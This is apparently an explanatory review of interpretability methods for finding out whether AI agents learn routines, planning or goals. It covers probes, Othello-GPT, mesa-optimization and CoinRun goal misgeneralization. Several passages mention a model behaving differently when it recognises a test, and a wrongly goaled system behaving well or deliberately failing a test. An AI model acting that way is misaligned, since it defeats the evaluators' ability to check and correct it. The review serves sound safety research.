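# Circuit-level interpretability as a test for learned routines and goals in AI agents

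## What happens inside an agent's network

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. With access to the weights, researchers can record every number a network computes, change any of them and run the network again. Early work was mostly on networks that classify images or continue text. Some newer work is on agents, systems that choose actions step by step in response to what they observe. Researchers want to know whether an agent has learned a particular routine in training, such as planning ahead, and whether it pursues a particular goal. Both questions matter for safety because an agent that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested.

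### From an observation to an action

A neural network is a sequence of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The observation (a chessboard, an image, a stretch of text) enters as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Each position in such a list is a neuron, and the values computed for a given input are the network's activations. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input. In an agent, the final list scores the available actions, so the network implements a policy, a mapping from what the agent has observed to its choice of action.

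The policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero is a convenient small example. It takes in one board position and returns a probability for every legal move in a single pass. The full engine also searches over possible moves, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A transformer treats its input as a sequence of tokens and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The tokens are fragments of words in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela.

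Each vector starts as an encoding of its own token, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers pass information to one another through it. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ of a standard transformer does the following:

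$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ stands for the vectors of all the tokens together. The final vectors are therefore the original encodings plus everything that any layer has added, which lets a researcher split the output into contributions from individual parts. (The parts still depend on one another, because each layer computes its addition from what earlier layers left in the stream.)

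The attention term, Attn, moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, 24 per layer in Leela. Each head computes a short query, key and value vector from each token's residual stream. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the others, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to that token's stream. The queries and keys therefore determine how much each token contributes, while the values carry the information itself. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term works on each token separately and transforms the information gathered there.

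Suppose White has a knight on f3 and Black an undefended pawn on e5. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads in Leela that mainly connect squares a knight's move apart. In a simplified picture, such a head could copy information about the pawn from e5 into the vector for f3, and an MLP could then combine "white knight here" with "loose pawn within reach". The network scores the move from f3 to e5 using only the final vectors of those two squares. The softmax function then turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities. If the only three legal moves scored 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

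### Game players and language-model agents

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses the network of one such agent, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. "Model-free" means that the agent has no explicit model of how its world responds to actions. Sokoban makes the agent easier to study because the whole observation fits on a small grid, there are few possible actions, and the agent makes one decision per step.

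At each step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model becomes an agent when the surrounding software recognises certain passages as requests to use a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, carries them out and adds the results to the text. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one scheme in which the text alternates between a thought, a tool call and an observation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which the language model is the policy. Developers also increasingly train it as one. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts older training, which optimised single replies, with training over long sequences of decisions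 in environments the model can only partly observe.

A single choice by a language-model agent, such as deleting a file, may come after thousands of tokens, each with its own pass through the network. Part of the computation that led to the choice is in the activations, and part is in the text the model wrote along the way. Most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviour that unfolds over many tokens among the things these methods still handle poorly.

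### What training settles and what it leaves open

A reward depends on what the agent does. The training algorithm estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the reward and adjusts the weights accordingly. No one specifies how the network should arrive at its actions. If two settings of the weights produce the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same reward. Which one training produces depends on the random starting weights, the details of the procedure, and which setting is easier to reach.

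Researchers have observed this on tasks simple enough to check. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Given the same training data, networks learned qualitatively different algorithms after small changes to the training settings and starting weights, and some ran several algorithms at once. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that generate the same image, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and others by ordinary training. Their internal representations look very different.

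Language models vary too, even when only the random seed differs between training runs. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten runs of one small model on completing sentences with the right name, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". All ten were 91 to 99% accurate. To find which attention heads carried the answer, He and colleagues replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those from a sentence that called for the other name, and checked whether the model's answer switched. The smallest set of heads that switched the answer more than 90% of the time had one head in two of the runs, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the last run, the smallest set they found had five.

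Such counts depend on the threshold chosen, so a difference of one head may mean little. But the runs also differed in how much their best single head could do alone. It switched the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and only 23.6% in another, a gap that is hard to explain by the choice of threshold. The arrangement can also change within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the best head's share fell from 93% to 29% during a period of training when accuracy never dropped below 94%. An analysis of one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

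Two computations can produce the same actions throughout training and different actions later, so it matters which one an agent has learned. In the video game CoinRun, the agent must reach a coin, which in training always lay at the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it and went competently to the end of the level. Heading for the coin and heading for the end had earned identical rewards in training, and the second appears to have been easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly on some training levels made the failure less common, but this remedy requires someone to have noticed the ambiguity beforehand.

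### Features and circuits

To find out what computation a network has learned, researchers need units to describe it in. The usual ones come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched the circuits programme. Researchers had already been inspecting individual neurons for years. *Zoom In* proposed studying the connections between them as well, and reverse-engineering a network piece by piece, roughly as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

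Their main subject was InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of neurons, sometimes just one neuron) that responds to some property of the input. Early layers contain features for edges and curves, and later ones for wheels or floppy ears. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, one neuron in a middle layer detects cars by combining features from earlier layers. Its incoming weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, so one can tell from the weights how it detects a car.

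If a description like this is right, researchers should be able to predict how editing the weights will change the network's behaviour. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The team also built a replacement for the curve detectors by setting its weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and it behaved much like the original.

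*Zoom In* also made a third, openly speculative claim, that the same features and circuits form across different networks. The evidence then was anecdotal and came mostly from low-level features such as curves. The results on modular addition and on random seeds are evidence against a strong version of this claim, so an investigator should expect to repeat at least some of the work for each new network. Olah raised a further doubt about agents in the same talk, saying that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack features that track anything meaningful. The Sokoban player does contain concepts useful for planning, so this is not true of all game-playing agents.

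From 2021 the programme moved on to transformers. An early find was the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue patterns from earlier in its text. Definitions have since loosened, and Barez and colleagues allow the parts of a circuit to be attention heads or whole MLP layers as well as features. One requirement has become stricter. A feature must affect what the network does, so a direction that merely correlates with some property of the input does not qualify.

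### More features than neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not responding to some subtle resemblance between them. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Such neurons may arise when a network spreads one feature over several neurons. In the layer after the car detector, for example, InceptionV1 has no neuron dedicated to cars and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons. Later layers can still tell whether a car or a dog was present, as long as the two rarely appear together.

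*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which two neurons represent three features. The features are the colours red, green and blue, with directions (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), spaced evenly around a circle. Multiplying the two activations by a colour's coordinates and adding the products gives a reading of how much of that colour is present. When only green is active, at full strength, the reading is 1 for green and −1/2 for each of red and blue. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero. When all three colours are active, different mixtures can produce the same pair of activations, as a dark red and a medium salmon do. If at most two can be active at once, each pair of activations corresponds to only one mixture.

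The first neuron's value is the amount of red minus half the green and half the blue. A reading of 0.5 could mean red at half strength or red and green both at full strength, and we can't tell which from this neuron alone. The information is all there, but it is stored along directions across the neurons rather than in individual neurons.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that such arrangements can arise from training alone. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually all active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Real networks have room for far more features, because a space of many dimensions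 has exponentially many directions almost at right angles to one another.

It is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results would apply to them, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons acquire several meanings even though there are enough neurons for each meaning to have its own. Searching for directions makes sense either way, and investigators now mostly do so, with tools such as probes (small classifiers that read one chosen property from activations) and sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of features).

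### Three sources of evidence

In internal analysis, researchers examine a network's weights and activations, and how its output changes when they alter them. Behavioural tests show what an agent does in situations the testers choose. Runtime monitoring tracks an agent's actions, written reasoning or activations while it is in use.

Behavioural tests need by far the fewest resources of these methods. They can show that an agent has an ability but not that it lacks one, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. They also cannot answer some questions, however many are run. Two tiny networks built by He and colleagues, one with feedback loops and one a plain chain, have the same output probabilities for every input at a fixed delay. No amount of input and output data at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit does so, at odds of 20 to 1, after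 about 17 trials.

Those networks have four units each. In a large model, internal analysis takes a lot of computing and skilled labour, and it may find one of the mechanisms that jointly produce a behaviour but miss the others. Monitoring must keep pace with the agent, on inputs that nobody selected in advance.

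## Deciding what would count as a routine, a planner or a goal

Suppose a researcher trains a probe that accurately predicts the position of the exit from a maze-playing agent's activations. She might report that the agent holds information about the exit, that it runs a routine for getting there, that it plans a route, or that reaching the exit is its goal. The result supports only the first claim. If she chooses her claim after seeing the result, she will be tempted to choose a stronger one.

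Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous janus (2022) describe a related problem in *Searching for Search*. A researcher starts with a broad hypothesis, such as that a network proposes candidate moves and compares them, and tests it with a linear probe. This tests only the narrower claim that the network holds candidate moves in a format a linear probe can read. The probe may fail even if the network compares candidates, because it holds them in another format, and it may succeed by detecting something that merely tends to accompany them. So the researcher needs to fix the claim beforehand, along with the result that would count against it.

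The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest. A goal "of its own" here means one that the network uses to select actions, whether or not its developers intended it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The network holds certain information | On new inputs, a probe reads the information from the activations clearly better than a similar probe reads it from the raw observation | No probe of the chosen kind does better than one given only the raw observation |
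| It runs a certain routine | The intermediate results of the routine appear in the activations, and changing one alters the later steps and the action as the routine predicts, in many situations | Changing the supposed intermediate results has no effect, or a different effect from the predicted one |
| It plans | The network represents possible future actions, keeps or revises them according to their predicted consequences, and acts on the result | The candidate actions stay the same when their consequences change, or altering them leaves the agent's behaviour as it was |
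| It pursues a goal of its own | Changing an internal representation of the goal redirects the agent, still competent, to a different outcome, and the agent follows this goal where it conflicts with others that fit the training | The agent follows a rival goal when the two conflict, or changing the representation leaves its choices unaffected |

### What planning requires

The conditions for planning come from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the study of the Sokoban player. It treats a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms such plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

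Definitions in reinforcement learning usually also require an explicit model of the environment. MuZero, for example, learns a model of its game and runs a tree search over the model's predictions. The Sokoban player has no such component, so under that definition it would not count as a planner, whatever its network computes. The three conditions allow an agent to predict consequences by any means, but are otherwise close to the definitions of planning used in classical AI and neuroscience. They cover only planning at the moment of decision, and exclude the use of a world model during training to improve a policy that later acts without looking ahead.

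Each condition rules out networks that might be mistaken for planners. A network might carry information about its next few moves only as a by-product of choosing the current one, in which case altering that information would not change what it does. Another might recall a single familiar route and follow it without checking where it leads. Evaluation is probably the hardest of the three to demonstrate, since the researcher has to show that the network drops or changes a plan because of its consequences. The chess study claimed only look-ahead and did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

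Behaviour can suggest planning without proving it. The Sokoban player solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move, as a planner should, but complicated rules of thumb that take several rounds of computation might also benefit from the extra time.

The Sokoban study also tested and rejected the hypothesis that the agent stores its plan as a list of its next actions in order. The researchers trained linear probes to read each of the next ten actions from a whole layer of activations, but these did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. This result rules out only a list in a format that a linear probe can read. A list in another format seems unlikely, though, because much smaller probes did well at reading a different kind of plan, organised by the squares of the board.

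### Optimizers and their objectives

Planning is a special case of optimization, an idea that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made central to discussions of AI safety in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of options (such as outputs, plans or policies) for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A training algorithm fits this definition, since it searches for weights that do well on the training objective. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses to select among its options is its *mesa-objective*. Training finds a mesa-objective that works well enough in the training environment, without anyone having written it down.

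On this view, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search. A person did the search earlier, by looking through possible designs. They therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is the objective a perfect observer would infer from what the system does. Anything has a behavioural objective, even if it is only the trivial one of behaving exactly as it does.

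A mesa-objective can differ from the training objective, just as heading for the end of the level differed from reaching the coin in CoinRun. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent earns the same reward whether it searches for routes to doors or to red things.

The failure in CoinRun doesn't show that the agent was a mesa-optimizer, because competent pursuit of the wrong outcome is weak evidence of internal search. Matthew Barnett argues in *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search* that an agent that merely switches between learned rules of thumb can also remain competent in a new environment while heading for the wrong outcome. Showing that an agent does no searching therefore wouldn't show that it is safe from this failure.

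Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise account of what an optimizer is. The definition's requirement that the objective be "explicitly represented" is particularly hard to apply. They count humans as mesa-optimizers, yet probably no part of the brain holds an objective function as a chess program does.

### Goals as predictions of behaviour

Another tradition sets internal structure aside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. They take a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome, and measure how much better one can predict the system by supposing that it pursues $U$ than by guessing at random. For a single decision $D$ among $n$ options, made after observing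 $S$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D\mid S)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

$\pi$ is the system's actual policy. The set $\Pi_U$ contains one model policy for each achievable level of success at $U$, namely the most random policy that reaches that level. Including every level lets a clumsy agent count as goal-directed.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and steps towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model policy also steps towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, about −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because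 the measure depends only on how well $U$ predicts behaviour, not on whether the mouse seeks or avoids outcomes with high $U$.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator includes. If $U$ may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function always rewards doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would be uninformative. If the system pursues something nobody included, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also holds only for the situations measured. Two almost identical policies that differ in their first move can reach different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the network might overcome both problems, though in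 2024 they thought measuring behaviour was more tractable.

Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent may miss a target through lack of ability or lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing an agent's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual return}-\text{random return}}{\text{return with full use of its abilities}-\text{random return}}$$

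In one task, a language model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The experimenters first give the model only the task of estimating a block's height and record its errors. They then simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. Suppose that random choice gives 15 cm on average, careful work would average 17 cm and the model's towers average 16 cm. The model then scores 0.5, because its average is halfway between the other two. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does its best.

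Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of the job. Those models are now old, and the method matters more than the scores. It measures how far a model applies itself to a goal it has been given. A model could score low because it was careless or because it was pursuing something else, and an investigator can't tell which from the score.

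### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much an ideal observer could learn from an agent's behaviour. They make generous assumptions. The agent acts on an internal model of the world and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. The observer knows the agent's utility and has unlimited data from the training environment, where the agent's beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct.

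Even then, the observer may be unable to say what the agent will do elsewhere. Suppose a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, and hidden traits of the patient affect both. Clinicians now want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that keeps their blood pressure fixed. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the training data exactly. In the first, B would help 80% of these patients and A 20%, so an AI with that model prescribes B. In the second, A would help 80% and B 40%, so the AI prescribes A. Across all the models that fit the data, the expected advantage of B over A could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

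They prove exactly when earlier behaviour rules out a decision after a change of this kind. Roughly, the condition is easier to satisfy when the new circumstances were already common in training. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range of possible decisions. But if the agent learns only that some part of its world has changed, and not how, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any decision.

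All of this assumes that the AI's goal is known. If the AI has adopted some proxy for recovery, the observer needs an assumption about how the proxy relates to recovery. Suppose the proxy registers success in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers. The range for B's advantage then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. Without an assumption of this kind, the range is −1 to 1, which includes every possible value.

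These results are a good reason to look inside an agent, since the observer lacks knowledge of its internal model and objective. They don't show that looking will succeed, because the "world model" in the proofs is a mathematical description that fits the behaviour, and the network doesn't have to contain anything with the same structure.

The limits of inferring goals from behaviour also depend on what the observer can do. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite an earlier result that an observer who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, provided the agent sees everything, maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. They add that a system with the wrong goal might behave well,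 or deliberately fail a test, when that served its purpose.

A more radical objection is that there may be no fact to discover. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) return to the mouse and ask whether its goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and whether it would settle for owning the cheese and eating it tomorrow. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to tell whether the mouse's goal includes it. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and reflects only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. They make the same objection to measures that use internal activations. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), a study of simulated creatures, also traces their apparent intentions to the observer, but its reason is that real goals require the right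 internal causal structure.

Any description of a goal can be replaced by a finer one, without end, but this is less of a problem when comparing two stated goals. An investigator can ask whether a CoinRun agent heads for the coin or for the end of the level without knowing everything about its goal. The objection does mean that a claim that an agent "has goal G" should list the alternatives that the evidence excludes.

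### Two maze solvers

Two hypothetical programs solve mazes on an 8-by-8 grid, where each maze has a single shortest route to the exit. The first runs a breadth-first search. It writes 0 on the exit, 1 on every open square next to it, 2 on the unnumbered open squares next to those, and so on until it reaches the agent. The agent then steps to a neighbouring square with a lower number. The second is a lookup table that stores one move for each position in each of 1,000 test mazes. An engineer copied these moves from the output of the search.

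The two programs act identically on those 1,000 mazes, so any score that depends only on their actions there, whether for accuracy or for goal-directedness, must be the same for both. But only the search program plans by the definitions above, because it works out where sequences of moves lead and acts on the result. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model of the second type, which learns the output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer.

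New mazes distinguish the table from the search. The table has no entry for an unfamiliar maze and must fall back on some default, such as a random move, whereas the search works as before. Moving one wall in a familiar maze may be enough to show the difference. A larger table would postpone the problem, but 64 squares that can each be wall or floor allow $2^{64}$ layouts, about 18 billion billion, which is far more than any network could store one by one. A 3-by-3 grid has only 512 layouts, so a complete table would match the search in every maze, and only an internal examination could tell them apart.

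Success on new mazes rules out the table but does not show that the agent uses breadth-first search. A different program might repeatedly block off dead ends until only one route is left. In mazes with only one route, this program always makes the same moves as breadth-first search. Mazes with loops would distinguish the two, because blocking dead ends does not remove a loop.

The search and the table clearly differ internally. The search produces numbers for squares that the agent has never visited, and these numbers grow with distance from the exit. In a maze with a short route and a long one, an experimenter could overwrite the search program's internal record so that a square on the short route counts as wall, without changing the observation. The agent should then take the long route, and the same edit should work in other mazes. The table has no such record, and changing one of its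 entries changes only the move from one position in one maze.

This experiment still doesn't identify the goal. If every exit in the test mazes is a red door, the search might start numbering from any door or from anything red. To find out which, an experimenter can try blue doors, or trace what determines which square receives the 0.

Training data is a poor guide to whether a network has learned a routine or a planner. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network trained on one long, complicated maze, under pressure to find a compact solution. A list of every turn might take more space to encode than a general method for finding paths, so training on a single maze could in theory produce a program that solves all mazes.

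### Where rules of thumb end and search begins

The two programs are extreme cases, and many trained networks may lie between them. Rubi Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, doubts that there is a boundary between the two kinds of program. A thermostat follows a fixed rule but can also be described as searching over the options "up" and "down". A chess program that clearly searches still relies on rules of thumb to decide which moves to consider and how good a position is. A single pass through a network has a limited number of steps, so any long search inside it must be an approximation built from simpler rules. Hudson tried to write a definition that covers everything people call search, and found the result too broad to be useful.

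The architecture adds to the difficulty because, as Kees and janus point out in *Searching for Search*, a transformer cannot send information back to an earlier layer during a pass. If a search needs to evaluate positions five times in succession, the network must learn the evaluation separately in five places. A transformer solving a maze might therefore number the squares near the exit as breadth-first search does and use cruder rules for the rest. Kees and janus also observe that people rarely solve problems by listing complete solutions. A chess player, for example, may look for threats that any good move has to meet. A researcher who checks only for complete candidate moves would miss a network that works this way.

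Hudson suggests looking for the parts of a search, such as scoring or modifying options, which are easier to define than search as a whole. Finding one of these parts would be evidence of search and a place to start looking for the others. It may not reveal a goal, since Hudson also suspects that many forms of search have no consistent objective.

Specific questions about how a program works have answers even when the broader question of how to classify it does not. For example, two researchers could disagree about whether blocking off dead ends is a kind of search, but still agree that a program that works this way keeps a record of closed corridors, and that marking one as open in that record should sometimes send the agent into a dead end.

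## Finding what information the agent holds

If a maze solver keeps a record of closed corridors, that record is somewhere in its activations, mixed in with everything else the network is computing. A researcher has to find it before she can edit it. She can train a probe to detect a property she chooses in advance. Or she can train a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into many patterns, then work out what each one represents.

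### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, saves the activations at one layer and labels each input with the property of interest, such as whether a given corridor is closed. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe then computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the saved vector of activations and $p$ contains one probability for each possible label. $W$ has one row of weights per label, so each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant from $b$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels more probable. A nonlinear probe does the same with a small hidden layer in between.

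The researcher tests the trained probe on new inputs, usually measuring its accuracy. When there are only two labels, another common measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

### What the score has to beat

A probe has its own weights, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this happens. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech from a set of 45 labels. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising which label goes with each word.

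A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe could learn almost any labelling of words. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

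Shuffling the labels among the inputs serves a similar purpose. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for small networks that track parity (whether a count is odd or even). Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50% accuracy, while those trained on the correct labels reached at least 99.97%.

Another control is to probe a network with the same architecture but random weights. This untrained network still passes on some information about its input, and the probe's score on it shows how much a probe can read before the network has learned anything.

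The control in the previous section's table was a probe given only the raw observation. It may seem odd that this could ever do worse, because a network computes its activations from the observation and so cannot contain more information than the observation does. But the network may have worked something out and put the result in a form that a simple probe can read. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a scale for measuring this:

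$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the best score possible using only a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible using the whole input.

Some well-known results look weaker on this scale. In earlier work, probes trained on the activations of Llama-2-Chat predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg found that a classifier given only short runs of text from the conversations got 0.92 to 0.98, because the role-played conversations revealed these attributes. The probes may well have found something in the model, but their scores aren't enough to show that they did. Probes that predict whether a statement is true did better. After training on comparisons of numbers, they reached 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier given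 only the text was at chance.

### The board inside an Othello network

The best-studied case is a network that predicts moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of squares, such as F4, and learned to predict the next one. No one told it that there was a board. (It also had no reason to learn strategy, so it is a test of what a network represents and not of what it wants.)

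Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. The best nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7%, against 25.4% for the untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not linearly.

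Earlier linear probes for the Othello board had been trained on the wrong labels, black and white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% with the black and white labels. Since the players alternate, "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A probe for black discs would therefore have to reverse its reading of the "mine" direction at every move, which a probe with a hidden layer can do but a linear probe can't, because it computes only a single weighted sum.

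Garg's floor is the accuracy of a classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores all later changes of colour. This classifier gets 80% of squares right. In Garg's reanalysis, the early linear probe for black and white got 74%, so it gave no evidence that the network was tracking the game. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99% against a floor of 81%, recovering 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. To close that gap, a probe needs information about which discs have changed colour.

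### Editing the board

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the board to choose moves, which these scores don't show. They changed the activations until the output of their nonlinear probe showed one disc in the other colour, then let the network finish its computation. If the network relies on this representation, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. To measure errors, they took as many of its top predictions as there were legal moves on that board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, where the network can't have been recalling a familiar position, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

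Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with simple addition. At each layer they replaced the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. This is good evidence that the probe had found a representation the network uses, though it takes other causal tests to trace how the network computes the board and turns it into moves.

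### Information the network doesn't use

Edits like these sometimes fail even when the probe succeeds. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the experiment on smaller Othello networks. A linear probe could read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of the full-sized one, but editing that representation did not change the predicted moves accordingly. The edits did work in a four-layer network.

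The task matters as well as the size of the network. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same architecture on Othello and on three games with simpler rules. They could read the board well from the activations in every case, but each simplification made edits less effective. In one of the games, discs never change colour and every game fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's colour follows from its square. A network trained on that game has little use for a record of colours, even if a probe can construct one. But edits also became much less effective in a game where the legal moves still depend on the whole board, so this can't be the full explanation.

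A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the network may not use the information, or may use it in a format that the probe's direction doesn't capture. Brodjian and colleagues found the second case in a simulated world of moving discs. Edits along the probe's directions failed to move a disc to a chosen position, but the network responded when they replaced its activations with the output of a separate map, trained to produce activations from the state of the simulated world.

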